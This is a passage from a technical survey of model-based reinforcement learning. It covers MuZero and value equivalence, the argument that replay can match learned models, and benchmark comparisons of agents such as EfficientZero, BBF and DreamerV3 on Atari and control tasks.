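These were records in 2019. At 60 frames a second, 20 billion frames is more than ten years of play, and 200 million is about 39 days. MuZero failed completely in some games despite its high median score. In Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are rare, it scored 0 after 20 billion frames, compared with 2,061 for R2D2 and 4,753 for the human tester.

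Hafner and colleagues later reported that DreamerV3 scored higher than MuZero overall on Atari at 200 million frames, with less computation. DreamerV3 used one GPU for 7.7 days per game, while the original MuZero had used 40 of Google's TPU chips for 12 hours. The results varied a lot between games. DreamerV3 scored 802,698 in Chopper Command to MuZero's 8,945, but only 10,977 in Alien to MuZero's 56,835. These scores are not comparable with the 2019 ones because Hafner and colleagues used "sticky" actions, meaning the simulator sometimes repeated the previous action.

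### Value equivalence

The theory behind MuZero's kind of model starts from one step of lookahead. For a policy π and any function v that assigns a number to each state, define

T_π v(s) = E[ r(s, A) + γ v(S′) ]

where E is the average over the action A that π chooses and the next state S′ that the environment produces. A model has its own version of this operation, T̃_π, which uses the predicted reward and next state. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, call a model value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of functions if T̃_π v = T_π v for every π and v in those sets. If the sets contain all policies and all functions, only an exact copy of the environment qualifies.

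A weaker condition leaves more freedom. Applying T_π over and over turns any starting function into v_π, the true value function of π. Grimm and colleagues therefore define proper value equivalence, which requires only that

ṽ_π(s) = v_π(s) for every state s and every policy π in the set

where ṽ_π is the value function of π in the model. They proved that if this holds for all deterministic policies, any policy that is optimal in the model is also optimal in the environment. Such a model can still be wrong about what happens next. In a small grid world, one of theirs moved the agent diagonally, which the real environment did not allow, and yet it gave the right value for every policy.

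Suppose an agent can go left into a red room or right into a blue one, with no reward for either move. The only move from each room is to leave, which gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. With γ = 0.9, both rooms have value 1 and the start has value 0.9, whatever the agent does. A model that merges the two rooms into one latent state predicts all these values correctly, so it is value equivalent for every policy and has one fewer state to learn.

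Suppose the reward for leaving the blue room rises to 5. Going right is now worth 4.5 and going left is still worth 0.9, but in the model both moves lead to the same latent state, so their predicted values must be the same. Updating only the predicted reward cannot fix this, so the agent has to relearn the part of the model that merged the rooms. A model that had kept the rooms apart, for example because it had to reconstruct the colour of the walls, would only have to learn the new reward.

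MuZero also has a weaker guarantee than the theorem requires. Grimm and colleagues showed that, under a smoothness assumption, reducing a simplified form of MuZero's loss also reduces the value-equivalence error, but only for the policy that gathered the data. The theorem requires value equivalence for all deterministic policies. When Grimm and colleagues also trained MuZero on the values of its past policies, its median score over the 57 Atari games improved slightly.

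Rewards and values can also provide too little information to learn from. Hafner and colleagues tested Dreamer on 14 tasks, preventing either the reconstruction error or the reward and value errors from shaping its latent state. Performance depended mostly on reconstruction. They had designed Dreamer around reconstruction, so the result may not carry over to MuZero.

### What the learned model contributes

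Schrittwieser and colleagues tested how much MuZero gains from searching. In Go, they gave the trained network up to ten seconds per move, about 100 times as long as in training. Its play kept improving with more time and matched that of AlphaZero, which searched with the true rules. In Atari, scores rose only slightly with more search, levelled off at around 100 simulations and then fell a little. Even with a single simulation, which amounts to following the policy prior, MuZero played well.

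Search made more difference during training. In Ms. Pacman, networks trained with more simulations per move improved faster, even though all used 50 simulations when tested. Schrittwieser and colleagues also trained a network of the same size on the same game by Q-learning, without search. It learned more slowly than MuZero and ended with a much lower score. This comparison is fairer than the one between MuZero and R2D2 in the table, but it covers only one game.

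*On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) examined the uses of search separately on eight tasks, including Atari games, simulated robots, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and Go on a 9-by-9 board. In the table, 0% is the performance of a randomly initialised policy and 100% is that of the full MuZero.

| Where the agent used full search | Median score |
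|---|---|
| Nowhere (one step of lookahead for training targets) | 46.7% |
| To choose actions during training | 66.7% |
| To compute training targets | 68.5% |
| Both of these | 90.3% |
| Both, and to choose actions when tested | 100% |

Most of the benefit therefore came from better training targets and better data. Searching at test time helped a lot only in Go and Acrobot, a task of swinging up a two-link pendulum. Deep search was rarely necessary, and looking two steps ahead during training gave reasonable results even in Go and Sokoban.

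When Hamrick and colleagues let trained agents search with the real simulator instead of the learned model, the median gain was only about two percentage points, so a more accurate model would not have helped much. They also tried breadth-first search, which examines every action equally, and performance collapsed even with the real simulator. The value network was unreliable for actions that the policy rarely took, so its errors could mislead the search even when the model was accurate.

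He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, measured the errors of MuZero's model on two simple control tasks, Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, and the Atari game Breakout. They compared the total reward that the model predicted for a sequence of actions with the total that the environment gave. Even for MuZero's own policy, the error grew with each further step, so the model was not fully value equivalent for the policy that had gathered its data. The error was larger for sequences that the policy was less likely to choose. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models from early in training were also inaccurate for the better policies that the agent learned later, which limits how far planning can improve a policy before the agent collects new data.

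He and colleagues then replaced the policy prior with equal probabilities for all actions, and the value network with random play inside the model. Planning failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout, and in Cart Pole it did much worse than the same search with the true dynamics. When they restored the prior, planning did better than the prior alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but not in Breakout. In Cart Pole, they confirmed that the prior steered the search towards action sequences whose value the model predicted more accurately. The prior thus limits model bias, much as Dreamer 4 does by penalising its policy for moving far from recorded human play, but it also means the search rarely explores strategies very different from the current policy.

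MuZero still succeeds at long searches in Go, partly because its model is more accurate there than in Atari games. Guei and colleagues trained MuZero with an added decoder that turns latent states back into images. In Go and Gomoku, the decoded boards stayed close to the real ones for many imagined moves. In Atari, moving objects blurred or vanished, especially beyond the five steps used in training. The model also overestimated some values in Go and underestimated others, so these errors partly cancelled when the search averaged over many states. In Breakout and Ms. Pacman, performance fell once searches reached thousands of simulations.

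### Chance

MuZero's dynamics function gives one next state for each action, so it can't represent random outcomes. This can bias planning. Suppose a door hides a prize or a trap with equal probability. After opening it, the agent takes a prize for a reward of 1 or walks away from a trap for a reward of 0. In its records, "open, then take" has always led to a reward of 1, so a model given only the actions predicts 1 for that sequence. Opening the door is worth only 0.5 on average, so the agent may open it even if leaving it shut would give 0.6.

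*Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) analyses this error but reports that MuZero did surprisingly well in random environments. One reason is again the policy prior. If the agent takes what is behind the door less than half the time, the prior steers the search away from the branch with the inflated value.

*Planning in Stochastic Environments with a Learned Model* (Antonoglou et al., 2022) introduced Stochastic MuZero, which removed MuZero's restriction to deterministic models. It splits each transition into two steps. The agent's action leads to an "afterstate", such as a backgammon board after a player has moved but before the next roll, and a random outcome then leads to the next state. The search tree alternates between states, where the selection formula picks an action, and afterstates, where the search samples an outcome from the learned probabilities.

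In a 2022 post about the paper, co-author Julian Schrittwieser wrote that the model had learned 21 possible outcomes per turn in backgammon, the number of distinct rolls of two dice. In Go it had learned one outcome per turn, and it played as well as the original MuZero. In the number puzzle 2048, it did far better than MuZero and beat the best earlier programs, which had used the game's true rules.

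## Whether a learned model saves experience

The usual argument for a learned model, as in *Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models* (2026), is that the agent needs real experience only to train the model. It can then learn a policy by trial and error inside the model, without further real experience. But a model-free agent can also reuse experience by replaying stored transitions many times, so a learned model saves experience only if it does better than replay.

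### Counting experience and computation

The most common test, Atari 100k, gives an agent 100,000 decisions in each of 26 Atari games. Each decision lasts four frames, which makes 400,000 frames, or 111 minutes of play. The human tester whose scores serve as the yardstick had about two hours of practice. The scale is the same as for MuZero's Atari scores, written as a fraction instead of a percentage:

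normalised score = (agent − random) / (human − random)

The average over games depends heavily on the kind of average. In Breakout, random play gets 1.7 points and the tester 30.5. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2021) introduced EfficientZero, a descendant of MuZero that got 414.1, or 14.3 on the normalised scale. Breakout alone accounts for more than a quarter of EfficientZero's mean normalised score of 1.94. Many later papers therefore use the interquartile mean (IQM), which pools the runs from all games, drops the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest.

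Atari 100k fixes the amount of experience but not the amount of computation, and extra computation can raise the score even without a model. *Bigger, Better, Faster* (Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2023) reported an IQM of 1.045 for BBF, a model-free agent that normally makes eight updates per decision. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox, 2026) measured 0.84 for BBF with two updates per decision. Both versions had two hours of play.

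### The replay argument

In 2019, three DeepMind researchers questioned whether the most common use of a model could save experience at all. The argument of van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides (2019), in *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?*, runs as follows:

1. Replay is a kind of planning, because it improves the agent's predictions without new experience.
2. For a state and action that the agent has recorded, replay returns what really happened. A model that fits the recorded transitions perfectly would return the same thing.
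3. An agent that uses such a model only to generate transitions from recorded states therefore makes the same updates as an agent that uses replay.
4. A learned model is imperfect. All else being equal, using it in this way should not be better than replay, and it takes more computation.

A learned model can also be worse than replay. In a simplified version of an example from van Hasselt and colleagues, an agent estimates the values of two states as w and 2w, where w is a single adjustable number. There are no rewards, so the right answer is w = 0. If every update starts from the first state and the model always predicts the second, then with γ = 0.99 each update moves w towards 0.99 × 2w = 1.98w, and w grows without limit. Replaying whole episodes prevents this, because an agent that enters the second state also leaves it, and the update from there pulls w back down. Van Hasselt and colleagues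 proved that, with linear value estimates like these, uniform replay of full episodes is stable, while the same method with a learned model can diverge.

They tested the argument against SimPLe, a model-based agent that Łukasz Kaiser and colleagues had published earlier that year. SimPLe learns to predict video frames and trains its policy only on imagined play. Kaiser and colleagues had compared it with Rainbow, a model-free agent that uses replay, but Rainbow's settings came from runs of 50 million decisions. For the smaller budget, van Hasselt and colleagues had Rainbow learn after every decision instead of every fourth, start learning after 1,600 decisions instead of 20,000, and use returns over 20 steps instead of 3.

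The retuned Rainbow matched SimPLe's median score after 70,000 decisions and was about 25% ahead by 100,000. It did better in 17 of the 26 games. Rainbow replayed 3.2 million transitions, while SimPLe generated 15.2 million. Generating a transition took more computation than looking one up in memory.

This showed that the earlier comparison had underrated replay. It is weaker evidence for the argument itself, because SimPLe does not quite fit the premises. SimPLe's policy chooses its own actions inside the model, so its imagined play includes actions the agent never took in those situations.

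### What replay cannot do

Replay contains only the outcomes of actions the agent took. A model can also predict the outcomes of other actions, although its predictions are only as good as its generalisation. This matters most when the agent plans from its current state, which will rarely be in memory in a rich environment. In a four-room grid world, van Hasselt and colleagues had an agent learn its values by ordinary Q-learning and use a learned table of transitions to search ahead before each move. Deeper search reduced the number of steps the agent needed to complete 100 episodes.

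Model errors also do less harm when the agent uses the model only to choose actions. As in Sutton's blocking experiment, an agent that acts on an optimistic error soon collects the real transition that corrects it. If the agent instead trains its values on the imagined transition, the error directly affects those values.

An agent can also run the model backwards, predicting which state and action might have led to a recorded state and then updating the predicted state. If the prediction is wrong, the agent updates a state that may not exist, which does little damage, while a wrong forward prediction corrupts the value of a real state. In the four-room world, backward planning learned faster than forward planning. With deterministic moves, it kept up with replay at first but ended slightly behind it. When 20% of moves went to a random neighbouring cell, the forward planner never reached the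 best policy.

Learning to predict may also improve the agent's representation of what it sees, even if the agent never plans with the predictions. Van Hasselt and colleagues did not discuss this possibility, but it has become central to interpreting the later Atari results.

### Atari after 2019

MuZero did poorly with so little data. In Ye and colleagues' implementation, it had a median score of 22.7% on Atari 100k, below the 41.5% of SPR, a model-free agent. EfficientZero makes three additions to MuZero:

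- **A consistency loss.** EfficientZero adds a comparison that MuZero's loss leaves out, training each predicted latent state to match the one computed from the real next observation. This gives the model hundreds of numbers to learn from at each step instead of little more than a reward and a value.
- **A value prefix.** If a Pong player stands still, it is easy to predict that the ball will get past but hard to predict in which frame. EfficientZero therefore predicts the sum of rewards over several steps instead of each reward separately.
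- **Fresher value targets.** The rewards in an old recording reflect the worse policy that the agent had then. The older the recording, the fewer of its rewards EfficientZero uses, and a new search with the current network estimates the rest.

The median rose to 109.0%, the first median above human level on this budget. Without the consistency loss it fell to 34.0%, without the value prefix to 55.2%, and without the fresher targets to about 84%. The consistency loss matters most of the three, but the experiment can't show why. It may improve how the network encodes the screen, or it may make the search more accurate. Ye and colleagues found that a decoder could rebuild recognisable images from predicted states only if the model had been trained with this loss.

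BBF has nearly the same loss, inherited from SPR, but never searches or trains on imagined experience. It predicts its own future latent states only as a training objective, and Schwarzer and colleagues found that removing this objective substantially lowered its score. The rest of BBF is an enlarged descendant of Rainbow, with a 15-layer network whose layers are four times the usual width. It partly resets the network at regular intervals to avoid overfitting to early experience. After each reset, it shortens its returns from ten steps to three. Enlarging the network alone did not help, since the performance of BBF's predecessor collapsed as its network grew.

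| Agent | Use of learned predictions | IQM | Runs per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientZero (2021) | search | 1.020 | 3 |
| DreamerV3 (2023) | imagined experience | 0.487 | 5 |
| BBF, 8 updates per decision (2023) | training signal only | 1.045 | 50 |
| Simulus (2025) | imagined experience | 0.990 | 5 |
| BBF, 2 updates per decision (2026 rerun) | training signal only | 0.84 | 5 |
| MeanQ-BBF, 2 updates per decision (2026) | training signal only | 0.96 | 5 |

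BBF and EfficientZero are effectively tied. BBF is slightly ahead on interquartile mean, but EfficientZero has the higher median (1.116 against 0.917 in Schwarzer and colleagues' table) and beats the human tester in 14 games to BBF's 12. They are good at different games. EfficientZero scored 25,558 in Asterix to BBF's 3,946, while BBF scored 6,615 in Kangaroo to EfficientZero's 724. Neither reached 100 in Private Eye, where the tester scored 69,571.

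The methods differ more in computation than in scores. BBF took ten hours per game on half of an A100 GPU with one CPU. EfficientZero took 8.5 hours on four GPUs and about 512 CPU cores. Hafner and colleagues converted training times to days on a single A100 and got 5.0 for SimPLe, 0.6 for EfficientZero and 0.1 for DreamerV3.

The agents also played under different rules. Hafner and colleagues noted that EfficientZero restarted levels early to get more varied data, received a signal when the player lost a life, and saw images at a higher resolution. DreamerV3 had none of these advantages, so its much lower score cannot be attributed solely to its use of imagined experience instead of search. BBF's ancestor SPR also used the higher resolution and the life signal, but not the early restarts.

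The figure for Simulus, a world model that represents observations as sequences of discrete tokens, comes from *Simulus* (2025) and shows that imagined experience can come close to the other two approaches. *Identifiable Token Correspondence for World Models* (2026) changed how Simulus decodes its predictions and improved its IQM further. Feigenbaum and colleagues worked on BBF, which is model-free. They trained five copies together and averaged their value estimates, which raised the IQM from 0.84 to 0.96 but used about eight times the computation. A single BBF network of roughly the same total size scored only 0.72 and used 14 times the computation.

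A model might also save experience by sharing what it learns between games. *Mixture-of-World Models* (2026) used one model for the whole benchmark and scored 110.4%, against 114.2% for STORM, an earlier world-model agent. The shared model took half the storage but did not raise the score for the same amount of play.

### Continuous control and 3D worlds

The same dispute arose in robot control, where actions are forces instead of button presses. MBPO, which Michael Janner and colleagues proposed in 2019, starts short imagined trajectories from stored real states and uses them to train SAC (soft actor-critic), a standard model-free algorithm. On a task where a simulated four-legged robot learns to run, MBPO did as well after 300,000 steps as SAC alone did after 3 million. The model could have contributed to this gain despite the replay argument, because the imagined steps use the current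 policy's actions rather than the old ones in memory. But MBPO also made many more updates per real step than SAC. In 2021, a model-free agent called REDQ matched MBPO by making about as many updates, using a group of value networks to keep them stable.

MBPO's advantage also depended on the benchmark. In *Stealing That Free Lunch* (2025), Barkley and Fridovich-Keil tested Dyna-style agents such as MBPO on the DeepMind Control suite, which has similar robots to the OpenAI Gym tasks and uses the same physics engine. On most of these tasks, adding imagined transitions made learning worse.

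Methods that search with the model have fared better. TD-MPC2 (2023) searches over short action sequences in a latent space, as PlaNet does, but adds a learned value for the final state, so it only needs to look a few steps ahead. It does not reconstruct observations. *EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) adapted tree search to continuous actions. The search considers a limited sample of actions, some from the current policy and some from a more spread-out version of it, so that it can find actions the policy rarely takes. EfficientZero V2 beat DreamerV3 on 50 of 66 tasks, including Atari games, with 50,000 to 200,000 interactions.

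Model-free agents have also improved. SimbaV2 (2025) is SAC with a network that keeps its weights and features at a fixed length so that learning stays stable as the network grows. It set a new best result across 57 control tasks without planning.

Hafner and colleagues compared DreamerV3 with model-free agents on the DeepMind Control suite at equal amounts of experience. On 18 tasks where the agent receives joint positions and speeds, DreamerV3 averages 754 after 500,000 steps, against 733 for D4PG and 705 for DMPO. Without one of those tasks, turning a spinner to a small target, D4PG would be slightly ahead of DreamerV3. DreamerV3 has a larger lead on 20 tasks with camera images, where it averages 786 after a million steps, against 705 for DrQ-v2.

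The gap was widest in 3D worlds. On 30 tasks in DMLab, a set of first-person mazes and puzzles, DreamerV3 reached 71.4% of human performance after 100 million steps. The model-free agent IMPALA reached 31.0% after the same number of steps and 66.3% after a billion. Hafner and colleagues cautioned that IMPALA's designers had not aimed for sample efficiency. In Minecraft, none of the three model-free agents they trained found a diamond.

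However, a world model does not make an agent explore. DreamerV3 scored 0 in Deep Sea, a small test where the only large reward lies at the end of a long, exact sequence of moves. Bootstrapped DQN, a model-free agent built for exploration, scored the maximum of 1.

### Prediction without planning

MR.Q, which Scott Fujimoto and colleagues introduced in 2025, is hard to classify as model-based or model-free. It trains an encoder to predict the reward, the next latent state and whether the episode ends, so it learns a model in the ordinary sense. But it learns values and a policy from real transitions, using the encoder's output as input, and never plans with its predictions. Fujimoto and colleagues call it model-free. By that standard, which depends on how an agent uses its predictions rather than whether it learns to make them, BBF is also model-free.

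If predictive representations were the only benefit of a model, MR.Q should do as well as agents that plan. Results on Atari 100k are mixed. *NASDAQ* (2026) reports that MR.Q scored lower than DreamerV3 in Battle Zone (6,350 to 20,300) and Bank Heist (23 to 398), but higher in Breakout (18 to 10) and Freeway (19 to 0). The two agents differ in so many other ways that these gaps cannot be attributed to planning.

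DreamerV3 performed worse when Hafner and colleagues blocked its reconstruction error than when they blocked its reward and value errors, which suggests that much of its advantage also lies in representation. Because the reconstruction error doesn't depend on rewards, they suggested that future versions could pretrain on data without rewards. The experiment cannot separate the benefit of better representation from that of imagined practice, because the actor trained on imagined experience in every case and a poor representation also makes that experience less accurate. Dreamer 4's last training phase is a better test of imagined practice, because the world model stayed fixed while the policy improved.

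Hafner and colleagues also trained six sizes of DreamerV3, from 12 million to 400 million parameters, on a DMLab task and on Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game. Models that were larger or made more updates per real step scored higher and needed less interaction to reach a given score. More computation also made BBF, a model-free agent, more sample-efficient, but BBF needed resets and other safeguards against overfitting to benefit from a larger network, while DreamerV3 used the same settings at every size.

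### Using the model only for search

A recent robotics method follows van Hasselt and colleagues' advice almost exactly. Dong, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Q-Learning with World Models*, use the model to choose actions, both while collecting data and in the final test, but train the policy and the value network only on real transitions. Before each action, the method does the following:

1. The policy proposes several actions.
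2. The world model predicts what would follow each one, and the policy proposes further actions from there, to a small fixed depth. The search keeps only the most promising branches.
3. Each proposed action gets the average of two scores: the Q-value that the value network assigns to it directly, and the value of the imagined states that follow it.
4. The robot takes an action with a high score.

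The direct Q-value doesn't depend on the world model, so a bad prediction can distort only half of the score. On two sets of simulated manipulation tasks, Robomimic and LIBERO, Dong and colleagues found that the method learned from less interaction than strong model-free agents and ended with better performance. However, they pretrained the world model on recorded transitions, and for camera images they started from a video generator with 5 billion parameters. The method therefore needs less new interaction with the task partly because it uses experience that someone else had already collected.

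A model supplied in advance can save much more experience than a learned one. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning*, gave the coding agent Codex the source code of simulated environments and had it write a control program for each. The programs matched or beat conventional reinforcement learning with far less interaction, and some worked without any trial runs. This approach works only where the environment's rules exist as readable code, which is not the case for a physical robot.

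### What theory proves for small problems

For problems with a finite number of states and actions, it is possible to calculate how much experience a method needs. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) covers three settings: the agent can sample any state and action, it has to explore by acting, or it has only a fixed set of recordings. Model-based methods estimate the transition probabilities from the data and then plan as if those estimates were exact. They achieve the best possible sample efficiency in all three settings, even when data are very scarce. Standard Q-learning is less efficient in some cases.

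The size of the gap is known for the first setting. With S states and A actions, learning the optimal values to within an error of ε takes a number of samples on the order of

- S A / ((1 − γ)³ ε²) for the model-based method
- S A / ((1 − γ)⁴ ε²) for standard Q-learning

ignoring constants and logarithms. At γ = 0.99 the second is 100 times the first.

This does not refute the replay argument, because standard Q-learning in these proofs uses each sample only once. In a finite problem, the stored transitions contain the same counts that the model-based method uses to estimate its probabilities. An agent that replayed them until its values stopped changing would reach the same answer as one that planned with the estimated model, but it would lose Q-learning's main practical advantage, its low memory use. Chen and colleagues list as an open question whether any model-free method can be optimal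 in every case while keeping that advantage. Their proofs cover tables of states and do not extend to neural networks that have to generalise from images.
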